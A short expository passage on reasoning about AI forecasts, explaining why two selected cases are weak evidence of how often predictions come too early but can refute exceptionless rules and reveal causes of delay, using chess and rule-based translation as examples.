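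Even two cases chosen at random would be very weak evidence of how often AI forecasts are too early. If only 22 per cent of all AI forecasts were too early, two picked at random would still both be early about one time in twenty (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). The true share could therefore be almost anything from a fifth upwards. These two cases are weaker evidence still, because people chose them for their failed forecasts.

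Two cases can disprove a rule that allows no exceptions. Kasparov's prediction of "never" was too late, so AI forecasts are not always too early. Rule-based translation disproves the claim that faster computers always bring better performance, because it stayed poor while computers became thousands of times as fast. The cases can also show what causes a delay. In chess, each extra ply of search required a computer six times as fast. Checking whether a new problem has the same obstacle is more useful to a forecaster than multiplying someone else's predicted wait by four.
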